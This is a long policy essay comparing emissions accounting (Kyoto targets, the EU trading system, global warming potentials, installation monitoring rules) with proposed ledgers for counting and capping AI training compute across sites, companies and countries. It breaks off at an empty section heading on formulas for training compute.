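# Greenhouse gas accounting for sites, companies and countries as a template for AI compute ledgers

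## Background: how emissions and AI compute are counted

Greenhouse gas accounting means working out how much greenhouse gas a site, company or country releases in a given period, and deciding whose account the gas belongs in. Its basic document is the emissions inventory, a list of sources and their emissions for a stated boundary and period. Governments and companies have been writing rules for these inventories since the 1990s. Some researchers and legislators now want to limit the arithmetic that developers use to train AI models, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute cap is a legal limit on these operations, and a compute ledger assigns them to sites, companies and countries so that an authority can check them against the cap.

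An inventory's stated boundary determines which emissions it includes. Suppose a cement works in Poland emits 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year and belongs to a German company. The works reports 500,000 tonnes as a site, and the company includes the same tonnes in its total. Poland also includes them in its national total, but Germany does not, because the gas is emitted in Poland. All three entries are correct because each account has a different boundary. Adding overlapping accounts together, however, causes double counting. For example, if two companies each include the cement works in full and a regulator sums their reports, the total contains the same tonnes twice.

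### Three regimes for emissions

The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, which together were to bring emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Governments adopted it in December 1997 to turn the general promises of the 1992 UN climate convention into numerical targets, and it entered into force in February 2005. A country's inventory total showed whether it had met its target or needed to buy emission units from abroad. The targets bound only countries that ratified the protocol and remained in it. The United States signed but never ratified, and Canada gave notice of withdrawal in 2011. A second round of targets ran until 2020. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target but still requires it to report an inventory.

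The EU Emissions Trading System sets obligations for each installation, the site-level unit for permits and reporting. It started in January 2005 under a 2003 directive, partly to help the EU meet its Kyoto target cheaply, and covers roughly 10,000 power stations and industrial plants, as well as airlines and shipping companies. The EU limits the number of allowances, each of which permits the emission of one tonne of CO2 equivalent (the common unit for different gases). After each year, the operator of an installation is required by law to surrender one allowance for every tonne the site emitted.

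Companies have received many allowances for free. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives the two usual formulas for allocating them. Grandfathering multiplies a company's historical emissions H by a factor γ between zero and one, so its allocation is A = γH. Benchmarking multiplies current output O by an approved rate of emissions per unit of output B and an adjustment factor C, so A = O × B × C. Both formulas need trustworthy records before any allowances are issued. EU governments did not have them in 2005, so they based allowances for the first years largely on estimates. When the first verified site figures came out in spring 2006, emissions were lower than the number of allowances. The price roughly halved within days and was close to zero by the end of 2007.

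The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is a set of standards for companies. Two non-governmental bodies, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, launched it in 1998. They published its corporate standard in 2001 and revised it in 2004. According to SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, its purpose was to settle who should be responsible for what in a supply chain. The protocol is not legally binding by itself, but lawmakers have begun to adopt it, as California did in a 2023 disclosure law for large companies. Companies use the resulting emissions total to report to investors and customers and to track targets that they have mostly set themselves, but they do not surrender allowances against it.

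Emissions totals thus have legal force mainly for sites and countries. Company totals, which require the most judgement to calculate, have mostly been used for disclosure.

### Training compute as a proxy for capability

Training compute is the number of operations used to train an AI model, under a stated rule about what counts. It is measured in FLOP, while the speed of computation is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that sixteen H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia), running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. Bornstein and Bedi wrote in January 2026 that the largest training runs were approaching 10^27 FLOP, which would take the same chips two thousand years.

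Regulators use compute as a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capabilities, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before its developer trains it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives four reasons for choosing compute. It correlates with capability. A developer can estimate it before training and knows it before release. Outsiders such as cloud providers can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so a rule based on it falls on the developers with the most money.

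The first reason rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls as compute rises. The loss is roughly proportional to 1/x^k, where x is compute and k is a small positive number. In 2020, OpenAI researchers estimated k at about 0.05 for language models. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Modest drops in loss have accompanied large gains in what models can do, but scaling laws don't directly predict whether a model can write malware or help design a pathogen.

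The correlation has also weakened, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. Algorithms improve every year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model. Developers also let models run for longer when answering, which uses compute after training has finished, and they train new models on text that older models wrote. Running models (inference) uses a lot of compute too. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI's 2.5 billion prompts a day, at about 8 × 10^14 FLOP each, come to around 10^27 FLOP a year, about as much as a frontier training run. Erben and colleagues still consider training compute the best measure available before release, but they recommend it only for picking out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny. They advise against using a fixed compute threshold to track a fixed level of capability over time.

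A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether an old boiler or a new one released it, but 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model in 2026 than it did in 2023. A compute ledger could therefore be perfectly accurate and still become a worse measure of the danger it was meant to track.

### Thresholds and caps

Most existing rules use compute as a threshold that triggers further scrutiny. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law article, treats it as a way to identify models that warrant a regulator's attention. The EU's AI Act is the main example in force. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic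 risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. If the provider convinces the Commission that the model lacks such capabilities, these extra duties no longer apply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines. The rule does not limit how much compute a developer may use to train a model.

A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would cap training compute by prohibiting any run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. For further training of existing models, the ban would start at 10^23 FLOP. The EU's threshold is ten times higher than the treaty's 10^24 ceiling, so a model that only just triggers European duties would be well over the treaty's limit. An earlier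 draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has a similar ban as its main provision. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) outlines technical and regulatory mechanisms for preventing runs above a critical size.

The two kinds of rule need different standards of accounting. If a developer and the Commission disagree by a fifth about the training compute of a model near 10^25 FLOP, an error leads to some paperwork or delays it, and the developer can contest the classification anyway. Under a cap, the outcome of the same disagreement determines whether the run was legal. Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, among other things, and they let the head of the treaty's technical body change the thresholds immediately for thirty days in an emergency. Neither provision helps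 with measuring a run close to the threshold.

The treaty's cap also differs from an emissions cap in what it covers. The EU limits total allowances for all installations over a period, because the effect on the atmosphere depends on total emissions. The treaty limits each run separately, so ten approved runs of 9 × 10^23 FLOP would all be lawful. Applying such a limit requires adding up compute across sites only when a single run is spread over several of them. A cap on a developer's or country's annual compute use would require a complete set of accounts.

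### Who keeps compute accounts now

None of the laws in force by December 2026 or the leading proposals appears to contain a compute ledger with site, company and country levels. Several contain one level, and a few contain parts of two.

The AI Act relies on a compute figure that the provider reports for each model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closer to a two-sided record by requiring reports both from developers of very large models and from cloud companies that hosted clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking between the machines. In principle, officials could have compared the two sets of reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone had tested how accurate or complete such reports would be when someone had a reason to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that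 existing regimes have no independent technical way to check whether reported training compute is accurate or whether developers have disclosed all the relevant runs.

The late-2026 proposals in Congress differ in whether they cover sites or developers. A bill from Representatives Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would make AI data centres above 50 megawatts report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Reporting would be by site, as in the EU's trading system, but would cover environmental footprint rather than FLOP. The draft SAFE AI Act applies to developers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would let a federal agency make companies adhere to bounds "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute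 is an obvious input, so the agency could presumably set a company-level cap under that wording, but it would have to create the accounting rules itself.

Bornstein and Bedi borrow most directly from emissions trading. They propose yearly allowances, measured in units of power, that companies could trade and save. Their scheme covers only inference because they think a cap on training would be harsh and unrealistic.

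The treaty proposals have the most extensive mechanisms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of the proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and five of those also include reporting of how much compute the chips' users consume. Under one of the five, the draft by Scher and colleagues, each country would file a register of every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, with location, chip type, quantity and serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days. The register would record each country's hardware by site, while separate reports on individual training runs would cover operations. None of the comparison's policy categories covers adding up operations into a total for a company or a country, but the categories are broad, so a proposal could include such totals without the comparison showing it.

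Money and carbon have accounting standards, but CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, finds no generally accepted standard for compute. More is also known about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but identified the facilities that house only 15% of them. Epoch looked only for large, visible sites, so a government with legal powers would find more. Still, an emissions regulator usually starts from a known site and works towards its owner, while a compute regulator may have to start from the owner and find the site.

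### The case of Alder and Birch

A fictional case shows the difficulties. Alder is an AI developer headquartered in country X, and Birch is a cloud provider headquartered in country Y. Alder trains at three sites for 100 days.

| Site | Location | Owner | Whose jobs it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | Country X | Alder | Alder's |
| Site 2 | Country Y | Birch, which rents it to Alder | Alder's |
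| Site 3 | Country Z | Alder 40%, Birch 60% | Alder's only |

Site 1 is easy to assign because only one company and one country have any claim to its operations. At Site 2, Alder runs its training on Birch's machines, and each company could reasonably record the work or leave it to the other. Alder owns 40% of the building at Site 3 but uses all of it, so its share of the operations could be 40% or 100%, depending on the rule for company boundaries.

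More than one country can also claim the same site. Under the draft treaty, Y would list Site 2's chips in its register and Z would list Site 3's. X would have to report the training itself, if Alder counts as an entity within X's jurisdiction regardless of where its jobs run. If every company with a plausible claim to a site entered it in full, the company accounts would show five site entries for three sites. If every country did the same, based on either the site's location or the home of a company involved, the national accounts would show six. If each party left the shared sites to someone else, only Site 1 would appear.

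## Choosing a common unit: CO2 equivalents and floating-point operations

An authority needs a common unit to add up entries from different sites. Landfills release methane and power stations release carbon dioxide (CO2), and a tonne of methane traps far more heat than a tonne of CO2. Emissions regimes therefore multiply the mass of each gas by a conversion factor, its global warming potential (GWP), and add the results as CO2 equivalent (CO2e). AI chips raise a similar problem because they can do arithmetic on longer or shorter numbers, and a chip gets through more operations in a day when the numbers are short.

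### How global warming potential works

The GWP of a gas compares the heat that one kilogram of it traps over a chosen period with the heat that one kilogram of CO2 traps over the same period:

GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ a_gas × C_gas(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ a_CO2 × C_CO2(t) dt

H is the time horizon in years. Both integrals start with the release of one kilogram at time zero. C(t) is the amount still in the air after t years, and a is the gas's radiative efficiency, the extra energy the atmosphere traps for each added kilogram. Their product is the radiative forcing, a change in the planet's energy balance. Each integral adds up this forcing until year H and excludes any forcing after that.

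Methane traps much more heat per kilogram than CO2, but its atmospheric lifetime is only about twelve years. According to the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, the total heat trapped by a methane emission levels off after about five decades, while that of CO2 keeps growing for centuries. Methane's global warming potential (GWP), which is the ratio of these totals for equal masses, therefore falls as the time horizon lengthens. In the panel's 2013 assessment, it is 84 over 20 years and 28 over 100 years.

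The GWP formula gives every year up to the horizon the same weight and every later year none, and it uses forcing as a proxy for the damage people care about (IPCC, 2007). Two sets of emissions with equal CO2e totals can warm the planet on different schedules. At a GWP of 28, 1,000 tonnes of methane and 28,000 tonnes of CO2 have the same total, but the methane does most of its warming in the first few decades, while the CO2 continues for centuries. The IPCC's 2013 assessment calls the name "global warming potential" somewhat misleading and suggests "relative cumulative forcing index" instead.

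### The same methane under different tables

Suppose a landfill emits 1,000 tonnes of methane in a year. The Offset Guide (2019), a reference work on carbon offsets, lists the GWP values from successive IPCC reports. The table applies some of these values to the landfill's emissions and adds two alternatives from the IPCC's 2013 assessment.

| Conversion factor | Value | CO2e of 1,000 tonnes of methane |
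|---|---|---|
| 100-year GWP, 1996 | 21 | 21,000 tonnes |
| 100-year GWP, 2007 | 25 | 25,000 tonnes |
| 100-year GWP, 2013 | 28 | 28,000 tonnes |
| 100-year GWP, 2013, with carbon-cycle feedbacks | 34 | 34,000 tonnes |
| 20-year GWP, 2013 | 84 | 84,000 tonnes |
| 100-year temperature potential, 2013 | 4 | 4,000 tonnes |

The landfill's total rises by a third from row one to row three, although it emits no more gas. Scientists revised methane's 100-year value as their estimates improved and the atmosphere changed. The revisions are small compared with the remaining uncertainty in that value, which the IPCC put at plus or minus 40% in 2013.

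Changing the horizon to 20 years has a much larger effect. It triples the landfill's total, and no measurement could show that this is wrong. The 2013 assessment finds no scientific argument for choosing 100 years over other periods and calls the choice a value judgement, because it depends on how much weight people give to effects at different times. The panel's first report, in 1990, offered horizons of 20, 100 and 500 years only as "candidates for discussion". The last row of the table instead uses the warming in year 100 itself. By then most of methane's effect has gone, so the factor is only 4.

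Governments adopted the 100-year GWP for the Kyoto Protocol, using the IPCC's 1996 values. In 2013, the parties to the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, decided that industrialised countries would switch to the 2007 values in 2015. The IPCC's 2001 value for methane, 23, never entered these countries' official totals. The UNFCCC's *Common metrics decision* required all countries to start using the 2013 values by the end of 2024. The parties will consider by 2028 whether to update the values again.

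In its 2013 assessment, the IPCC judged that a value of 34 for methane, which includes carbon-cycle feedbacks, would probably be more accurate than the official one. The decision uses the table without those feedbacks, and it also leaves out a slightly higher value for methane from fossil fuels. In return, every country multiplies by the same number. The IPCC found that using an imperfect factor raises the global cost of cutting emissions only a little under ideal conditions, and that this increase is small compared with the savings from letting countries trade off one gas against another.

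### GWP* and its critics

Methane's short life causes a further problem, because a GWP total doesn't distinguish a steady source of methane from a steady source of CO2. If a herd of cattle emits the same amount of methane every year, then after a few decades the gas breaks down about as fast as the herd releases it, and the amount in the air stops growing. The herd keeps the planet warmer than it would otherwise be but adds little new warming, whereas a power station with constant CO2 emissions adds to the warming every year.

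One answer, which the 2013 assessment describes, is to put the gases in separate baskets and look at the cumulative total of long-lived gases and the yearly rate of short-lived ones. GWP*, which the Oxford physicist Myles Allen and colleagues proposed in 2018, keeps a single total instead. It treats a lasting change in the rate of methane emissions much like a one-off release of CO2. In a version that Michelle Cain and colleagues published in 2019, the entry for year t is:

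E*(t) = GWP × [4 × E(t) − 3.75 × E(t − 20)]

E(t) is the methane emitted this year and E(t − 20) is the methane emitted twenty years earlier. With a GWP of 28, a country that has emitted 1,000 tonnes of methane a year for decades gets an entry of 7,000 tonnes, a quarter of its usual CO2e total. A country that emitted nothing twenty years ago and now emits 1,000 tonnes gets an entry of 112,000 tonnes. A third country that has cut its emissions from 1,000 tonnes to 900 over those twenty years gets an entry of minus 4,200 tonnes, although it still emits nearly as much as the other two.

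Joeri Rogelj and Carl-Friedrich Schleussner objected in 2019 that GWP* is unfair when governments apply it country by country. Rich countries with large, old herds would get small or negative entries, while poorer countries with growing herds would get very large ones, even where their emissions per person are lower. Cain and colleagues replied in 2021 that the unfairness comes from how people use GWP*, and that the metric only describes warming more accurately. A government could, for example, start the account before the old herds existed and attribute the warming they initially caused to their owners. The reply seems right about the physics. But a government that replaced GWP with GWP* in its yearly inventory would be comparing the country with its own recent past, and would get the result that Rogelj and Schleussner describe. Official totals still use the 100-year GWP, though the UNFCCC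 (2022) negotiations left countries free to report other metrics as extra information.

### Counting operations at different precisions

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values and eight bits only 256, so calculations with 8-bit numbers involve more rounding. Erben and colleagues note that halving the precision typically doubles the operations per second on the same hardware.

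An accelerator (a chip built for AI work) might have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. If it runs for a day at 40% of that peak, it performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 = 3.456 × 10^19 operations. Switching to 8 bits doubles both the peak and the count.

| Precision | Peak speed | Operations in a day | Operations × bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 10^15 FLOP/s | 3.456 × 10^19 | 5.53 × 10^20 |
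| 8 bits | 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s | 6.912 × 10^19 | 5.53 × 10^20 |

European and American regulators use different columns of this table. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The accelerator's entry would therefore double if its user switched to 8-bit operations, a change far larger than the 30% error the Commission tolerates in a provider's estimate. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

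US export controls weight operations by their length. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, so by industry convention it counts as two operations. A chip reaches the rule's TPP threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip handles several precisions, the highest TPP counts. The accelerator in the example has a TPP of 16,000 at either precision.

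TPP measures a chip's maximum performance, and the export rules don't apply it to training runs. A compute ledger could extend it to runs by multiplying the number of operations by their bit length, as in the last column of the table. A day's work would then produce the same entry at both precisions.

Whether inspectors weight operations by bit length affects how much computation a cap allows. If they counted all operations equally, a thousand of these accelerators would reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues after 29 days at 16 bits, or 14 and a half days at 8 bits. If they weighted each operation by its bit length and set the limit to match 10^24 operations at 16 bits, a developer working at 8 bits could perform 2 × 10^24 operations.

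The better rule depends on how much an 8-bit operation contributes to a model, and the evidence suggests that it contributes nearly as much as a longer one. Erben and colleagues write that at equal FLOP, a model trained at 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained at 16. In *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026), a small image classifier trained with 8-bit and 6-bit numbers lost less accuracy than one might expect, and further training often narrowed the gap. In the scaling-law analysis of *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), shorter numbers add rounding error if the model's size and training time stay fixed. If the budget is fixed instead, and shorter numbers use less of it, the developer can train a wider model or train for longer, and the resulting model can outperform one trained with exact arithmetic.

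Weighting operations by bit length would thus undercount low-precision operations that are almost as useful as full-precision ones. For a cap on training, counting all operations equally looks like the better approximation, at least down to 8 bits. The evidence from an image classifier and a set of scaling laws doesn't show how frontier language models behave at 4 bits or fewer. TPP is better suited to export controls, since an export official doesn't know which precision the buyer will use.

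### An earlier unit that hardware overtook

The United States has already had to replace one unit of computing power. For more than a decade, it based computer export controls on "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. By 2006, cheap processors had gained special circuits for short numbers, used mainly by multimedia software. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), counting these operations overstated a machine's capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two. Ordinary processors could score as highly as the special-order supercomputers that mattered for national security.

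The replacement, "adjusted peak performance", counts only operations on 64-bit numbers. It multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors, a type common in supercomputers at the time, and by 0.3 for others. The 0.3 weight roughly reflects how the two types compared on a range of real programs. To convert an old threshold, officials looked for a chip that just met it, calculated the chip's score under the new formula and rounded up. The lowest threshold, for instance, roughly matched the performance of an Intel 386, a 1980s processor.

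In 2006, officials removed short operations from the unit because counting them revealed little about military computing. In 2023, the same agency introduced TPP to control AI chips, whose main selling point is their speed on short numbers. Each unit suited the computers and concerns of its time. TPP may also be becoming outdated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of a chip for China only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials evidently no longer considered processing speed alone a sufficient measure of a chip's usefulness.

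### Skipped operations and whole numbers

Mixture-of-experts models save computation by passing each piece of text through only a few of their many subnetworks. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parts. If a model has 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) but uses 40 billion for each word, the count should be based on the 40 billion.

A finer kind of sparsity sets half the parameters to zero in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them. Manufacturers often advertise a peak speed that includes the skipped operations, which doubles the figure. A ledger that used the advertised speed for the accelerator in the example would show 6.912 × 10^19 operations for a day at 16 bits, half of which never took place. TPP avoids this by using the speed for dense calculations, in which the chip skips nothing.

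A rule about floating-point operations may also miss arithmetic on integers (whole numbers), whereas TPP covers both. The AI Act defines its unit by reference to floating-point numbers, so a developer could argue that integer operations fall outside the threshold. This may matter in practice for designs such as BitNet, which Erben and colleagues discuss and which replaces most multiplications with very simple one-bit operations and additions. They recommend counting the operations that a chip actually performs, but they estimate how far BitNet would lower the count from its energy consumption, which is about 38 times lower per step. A ledger that used that figure would be measuring electricity instead of operations.

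### Effective compute and chip-hours

"Effective compute" is meant to account for improvements in algorithms. It multiplies the operations in a training run by an efficiency factor, which compares current training methods with those of a reference year. If today's methods need half as many operations for the same result, the factor is 2. Anthropic used effective compute in its 2024 safety policy to decide when a new model needed fresh testing.

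The size of the factor is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Over two years, a halving time of eight months gives a factor of 8, while five months gives 28 and fourteen months gives 3.3. A run of 10^24 FLOP could therefore count as anything from 3.3 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP under the methods of two years earlier. A legal limit could hardly be based on so wide a range. Better estimates would require retraining large models with and without each improvement, which Erben and colleagues describe as prohibitively expensive for researchers. They suggest that regulators might fund such experiments.

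A single factor for each year would also hide large differences between developers, whose best methods are trade secrets. If regulators instead gave each developer its own factor, a company that discovered a better method would use up its allowance faster, and so would have good reason to keep the discovery secret.

A ledger that counts chip-hours avoids the question of algorithms and most of the detail about operations. It records how long each chip was in use and converts that time into equivalent hours on a reference chip. The draft treaty already measures clusters in H100s. The Commission gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP/s, so the accelerator in the example equals 1.01 H100s, and a day of its time is about 24.3 H100-hours. This figure doesn't change if the chip runs at 8 bits or sits half idle. Chip-hours are easy to check, but they measure access to hardware more than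 work done.

Converting chip time to H100-hours still requires choosing a numerical precision. Nvidia's B200, a successor to the H100, is about 2.3 times as fast at both 16 and 8 bits. The B200 also has circuits for 4-bit numbers, which the H100 lacks, and at 4 bits it is about 4.5 times as fast as the H100 is at 8 bits. Counting one B200-hour as 4.5 H100-hours instead of 2.3 can roughly double a data centre's total.

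### What a fixed conversion table could settle

GWP works as a unit because radiative forcing is a physical quantity. Scientists can measure how strongly methane absorbs heat and how long it lasts, and they disagree only modestly about the result. The main dispute is over the time horizon, which governments can settle by agreement. Nobody has identified an equivalent of radiative forcing for compute. A model's prediction error can be measured, but it is too loosely related to dangerous abilities to serve this purpose.

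The value of an operation also depends on the stage of training in which it is used. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, an open language model. Training it to prefer better answers raised its average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 and took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 used to train the underlying model. They add that such methods can greatly improve particular skills with very little compute.

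Adding up emissions is also more meaningful than adding up operations. Two landfills that each release 500 tonnes of methane warm the planet as much as one that releases 1,000 tonnes, but two separate runs of 5 × 10^23 FLOP do not produce the model that a single run of 10^24 FLOP would. GWP also changes more slowly than the value of an operation. The IPCC expected the changing atmosphere to raise methane's 100-year GWP by 10 to 20% by 2100 in low and middle emissions scenarios, whereas Ho's central estimate is that an operation doubles in value every eight months.

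A fixed table for compute would still be useful. It could set the weight of an operation at each precision, say whether integer operations count, exclude skipped operations and name a reference chip. Without a common table, Alder might count all operations equally while Birch weighted them by bit length, and their records for Site 2 would not match even if both were honest. The ledger should also keep the unconverted operations by precision and hours by type of chip. National inventories already list the tonnes of each gas alongside the CO2e total, so that anyone can apply a different factor later.

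The table would need a rule for new number formats, because developers would otherwise move to whichever format it left out or weighted too lightly. It also could not compensate for better algorithms, so regulators would have to do that by changing the limit while keeping the same unit. Export controls offer a precedent for this kind of change, since their main threshold rose from 0.75 in 2006 to 70 by 2023 and was still measured in adjusted peak performance.

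Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year. A cap meant to hold capability steady would instead have to fall, by almost two thirds every year on Ho's central estimate. Each cut would outlaw training runs that had been legal the year before.

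## Measuring one site: EU installations and data centres

Once a regime has chosen its unit, someone has to count it at each site. Operators of power stations and factories in the EU follow rules that cover every step, from choosing a gas meter to filling gaps in the data. Data centres have no comparable routine for compute, although developers have two formulas for estimating how many operations a training run took.

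### An installation's year

An installation needs a greenhouse gas permit before it can operate. The national authority issues one after the operator, the company that runs the site, has shown it can monitor and report its emissions. The operator must also write a monitoring plan, which describes what it will measure, which instruments it will use, and how it will convert the readings into tonnes of emissions. The European Commission's *EU ETS Monitoring and Reporting* (2022), a short guide for operators, compares the plan to a recipe. The operator submits the plan with an assessment of what could go wrong with the data and evidence that its instruments are accurate enough.

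The authority has to approve the plan, so the operator and the authority agree on a method before they know what figure it will produce. The operator can't switch methods later just to get a lower total. Under the EU's monitoring regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2025), the operator needs new approval to add a fuel or to change from calculating emissions to measuring them.

The operator collects data from 1 January to 31 December and keeps the records for ten years. By 31 March it submits an annual report checked by an independent verifier. If no verified report arrives, the authority makes a conservative estimate of the emissions. The operator then surrenders its allowances from an account in the Union Registry, which works much like an online bank account. The surrender deadline was 30 April until a 2023 reform moved it to 30 September.

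### Where an installation begins and ends

EU law defines an installation as a stationary technical unit where listed activities take place, along with any directly associated activities that are technically connected to them and could affect emissions. The most common listed activity is burning fuel, which counts if the site's total rated thermal input exceeds 20 megawatts. Rated thermal input is the maximum rate at which the equipment can take in energy as fuel. Because it measures capacity, an authority can tell from the equipment whether a site needs a permit before it burns any fuel.

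The threshold applies to the combined capacity of all units on a site, except very small ones. A factory with three 8-megawatt boilers has a total of 24 megawatts and needs a permit, although none of the boilers would need one alone. Without this rule, a company could stay out of the system by buying several small boilers instead of a large one.

Authorities still have to decide which units belong together. In the *Judgment of 9 June 2016 on fuel storage site as an installation* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a power station's coal store was part of the installation. A coal plant can't run without coal, so the store belonged to the plant's technical process.

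The Granarolo case was harder. This Italian dairy company had a factory near Milan with a heating plant of more than 20 megawatts, so it held a permit. In 2013 it built a second unit on the site, of less than 20 megawatts, to produce electricity and heat. In 2017 it sold this unit to the energy company E.ON, which agreed to supply the factory for twelve years. Granarolo kept an option to buy it back, and E.ON needed Granarolo's consent for any building work on the unit. Granarolo asked the Italian authority to take the unit's emissions out of its permit. The authority refused, arguing that the unit was still connected to the factory and that, if separated, it would fall below the threshold and its emissions would no longer be covered by the system.

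In *Sentenza della Corte di giustizia dell'Unione europea* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Granarolo's favour, provided that the Italian court confirmed the facts. The judges treated the boundary as a physical question that the contract between the two companies could not settle. A connection that only supplies energy is not enough to put two units inside the same boundary, because almost every factory has one. The new unit would have had to be an integral part of the heating plant's process, but the heating plant could keep running if the unit stopped.

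The contract did matter to the separate question of who operated the unit. E.ON could raise production and sell electricity to the public grid, or cut production and pay Granarolo compensation. The judges concluded that Granarolo no longer controlled the unit's emissions.

The judges also rejected the argument that the sale had evaded the adding-up rule. That rule adds together units within one installation, so it cannot be used to show that two units are one installation. EU law does forbid purely artificial arrangements, but the judges saw no sign of one, since E.ON was running a real business. The sale was therefore lawful, even though the unit could keep burning the same gas in the same place without anyone having to surrender allowances for it.

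### Calculating emissions and measuring them in the chimney

Operators that burn fossil fuels usually calculate their emissions from the fuel they use:

emissions = fuel quantity × net calorific value × emission factor × oxidation factor

The net calorific value is the usable energy in each tonne of fuel. The emission factor is the CO2 released per unit of energy, and the oxidation factor is the share of the carbon that burns completely. Suppose a plant burns 10,000 tonnes of natural gas in a year. The regulation's standard values for gas are 0.048 terajoules per tonne and 56.1 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, and the oxidation factor can be set at 1:

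10,000 × 0.048 × 56.1 × 1 = 26,928 tonnes of CO2

The plant's operator must surrender 26,928 allowances.

An operator can instead install instruments in the chimney that continuously measure the concentration of CO2 and the flow of gas. The operator multiplies each hour's average concentration by that hour's flow and adds up the results for the year. The regulation requires this method for nitrous oxide, because the amount emitted depends on process conditions as well as inputs. An operator that measures CO2 in the chimney must also calculate it from the fuel as a check, and must test the instruments against a reference method at least once a year.

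### Accuracy tiers and missing data

The regulation sets up to four levels of accuracy, called tiers. Each tier has a maximum uncertainty over the whole year:

| Tier | Quantity of fuel | CO2 measured in the chimney |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5% | ±10% |
| 2 | ±5% | ±7.5% |
| 3 | ±2.5% | ±5% |
| 4 | ±1.5% | ±2.5% |

Larger sites must meet higher tiers. Installations that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year must in principle meet the highest tier for all but their smallest sources. The gas plant in the example emits less, so it needs only tier 2 for its fuel, which allows an error of about 1,350 tonnes.

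An operator can use a lower tier if a better instrument would cost more than it is worth, which the regulation determines by a formula. Suppose the plant's meter is accurate only to within 7.5%. Improving it to 5% would remove an uncertainty of 2.5% of 26,928 tonnes, or 673 tonnes. At the regulation's reference price of €80 per allowance, the improvement is worth about €54,000 a year, so the operator can keep the old meter if a new one would cost more than that.

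Sites that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year can submit a simplified monitoring plan, work out their fuel use from purchase records and apply tier 1 throughout, and they don't have to send the authority an uncertainty assessment. The example plant would qualify if it burned 9,000 tonnes of gas a year, which gives 24,235 tonnes of CO2. Rough figures do little harm at this size because an error of 7.5% is at most about 1,900 tonnes, while an error of 1.5% at a power station that emits 5 million tonnes is 75,000 tonnes. Small sites still have to report every year and surrender allowances for all their emissions.

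When data are missing, the operator must fill the gap with a conservative estimate, which tends to raise its bill. For a missing hour of chimney readings, it takes the average concentration and adds twice the standard deviation, a measure of how much the readings usually vary. If the average is 120 grams per cubic metre and the standard deviation is 6, the operator reports 132 for the missing hour.

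The rules for leaks from underground CO2 stores apply the same principle to uncertainty. If the uncertainty of the estimate exceeds 7.5%, the operator adds the excess to the reported figure. An estimate of 1,000 tonnes with an uncertainty of 12.5% becomes 1,050 tonnes.

### Two formulas for training compute

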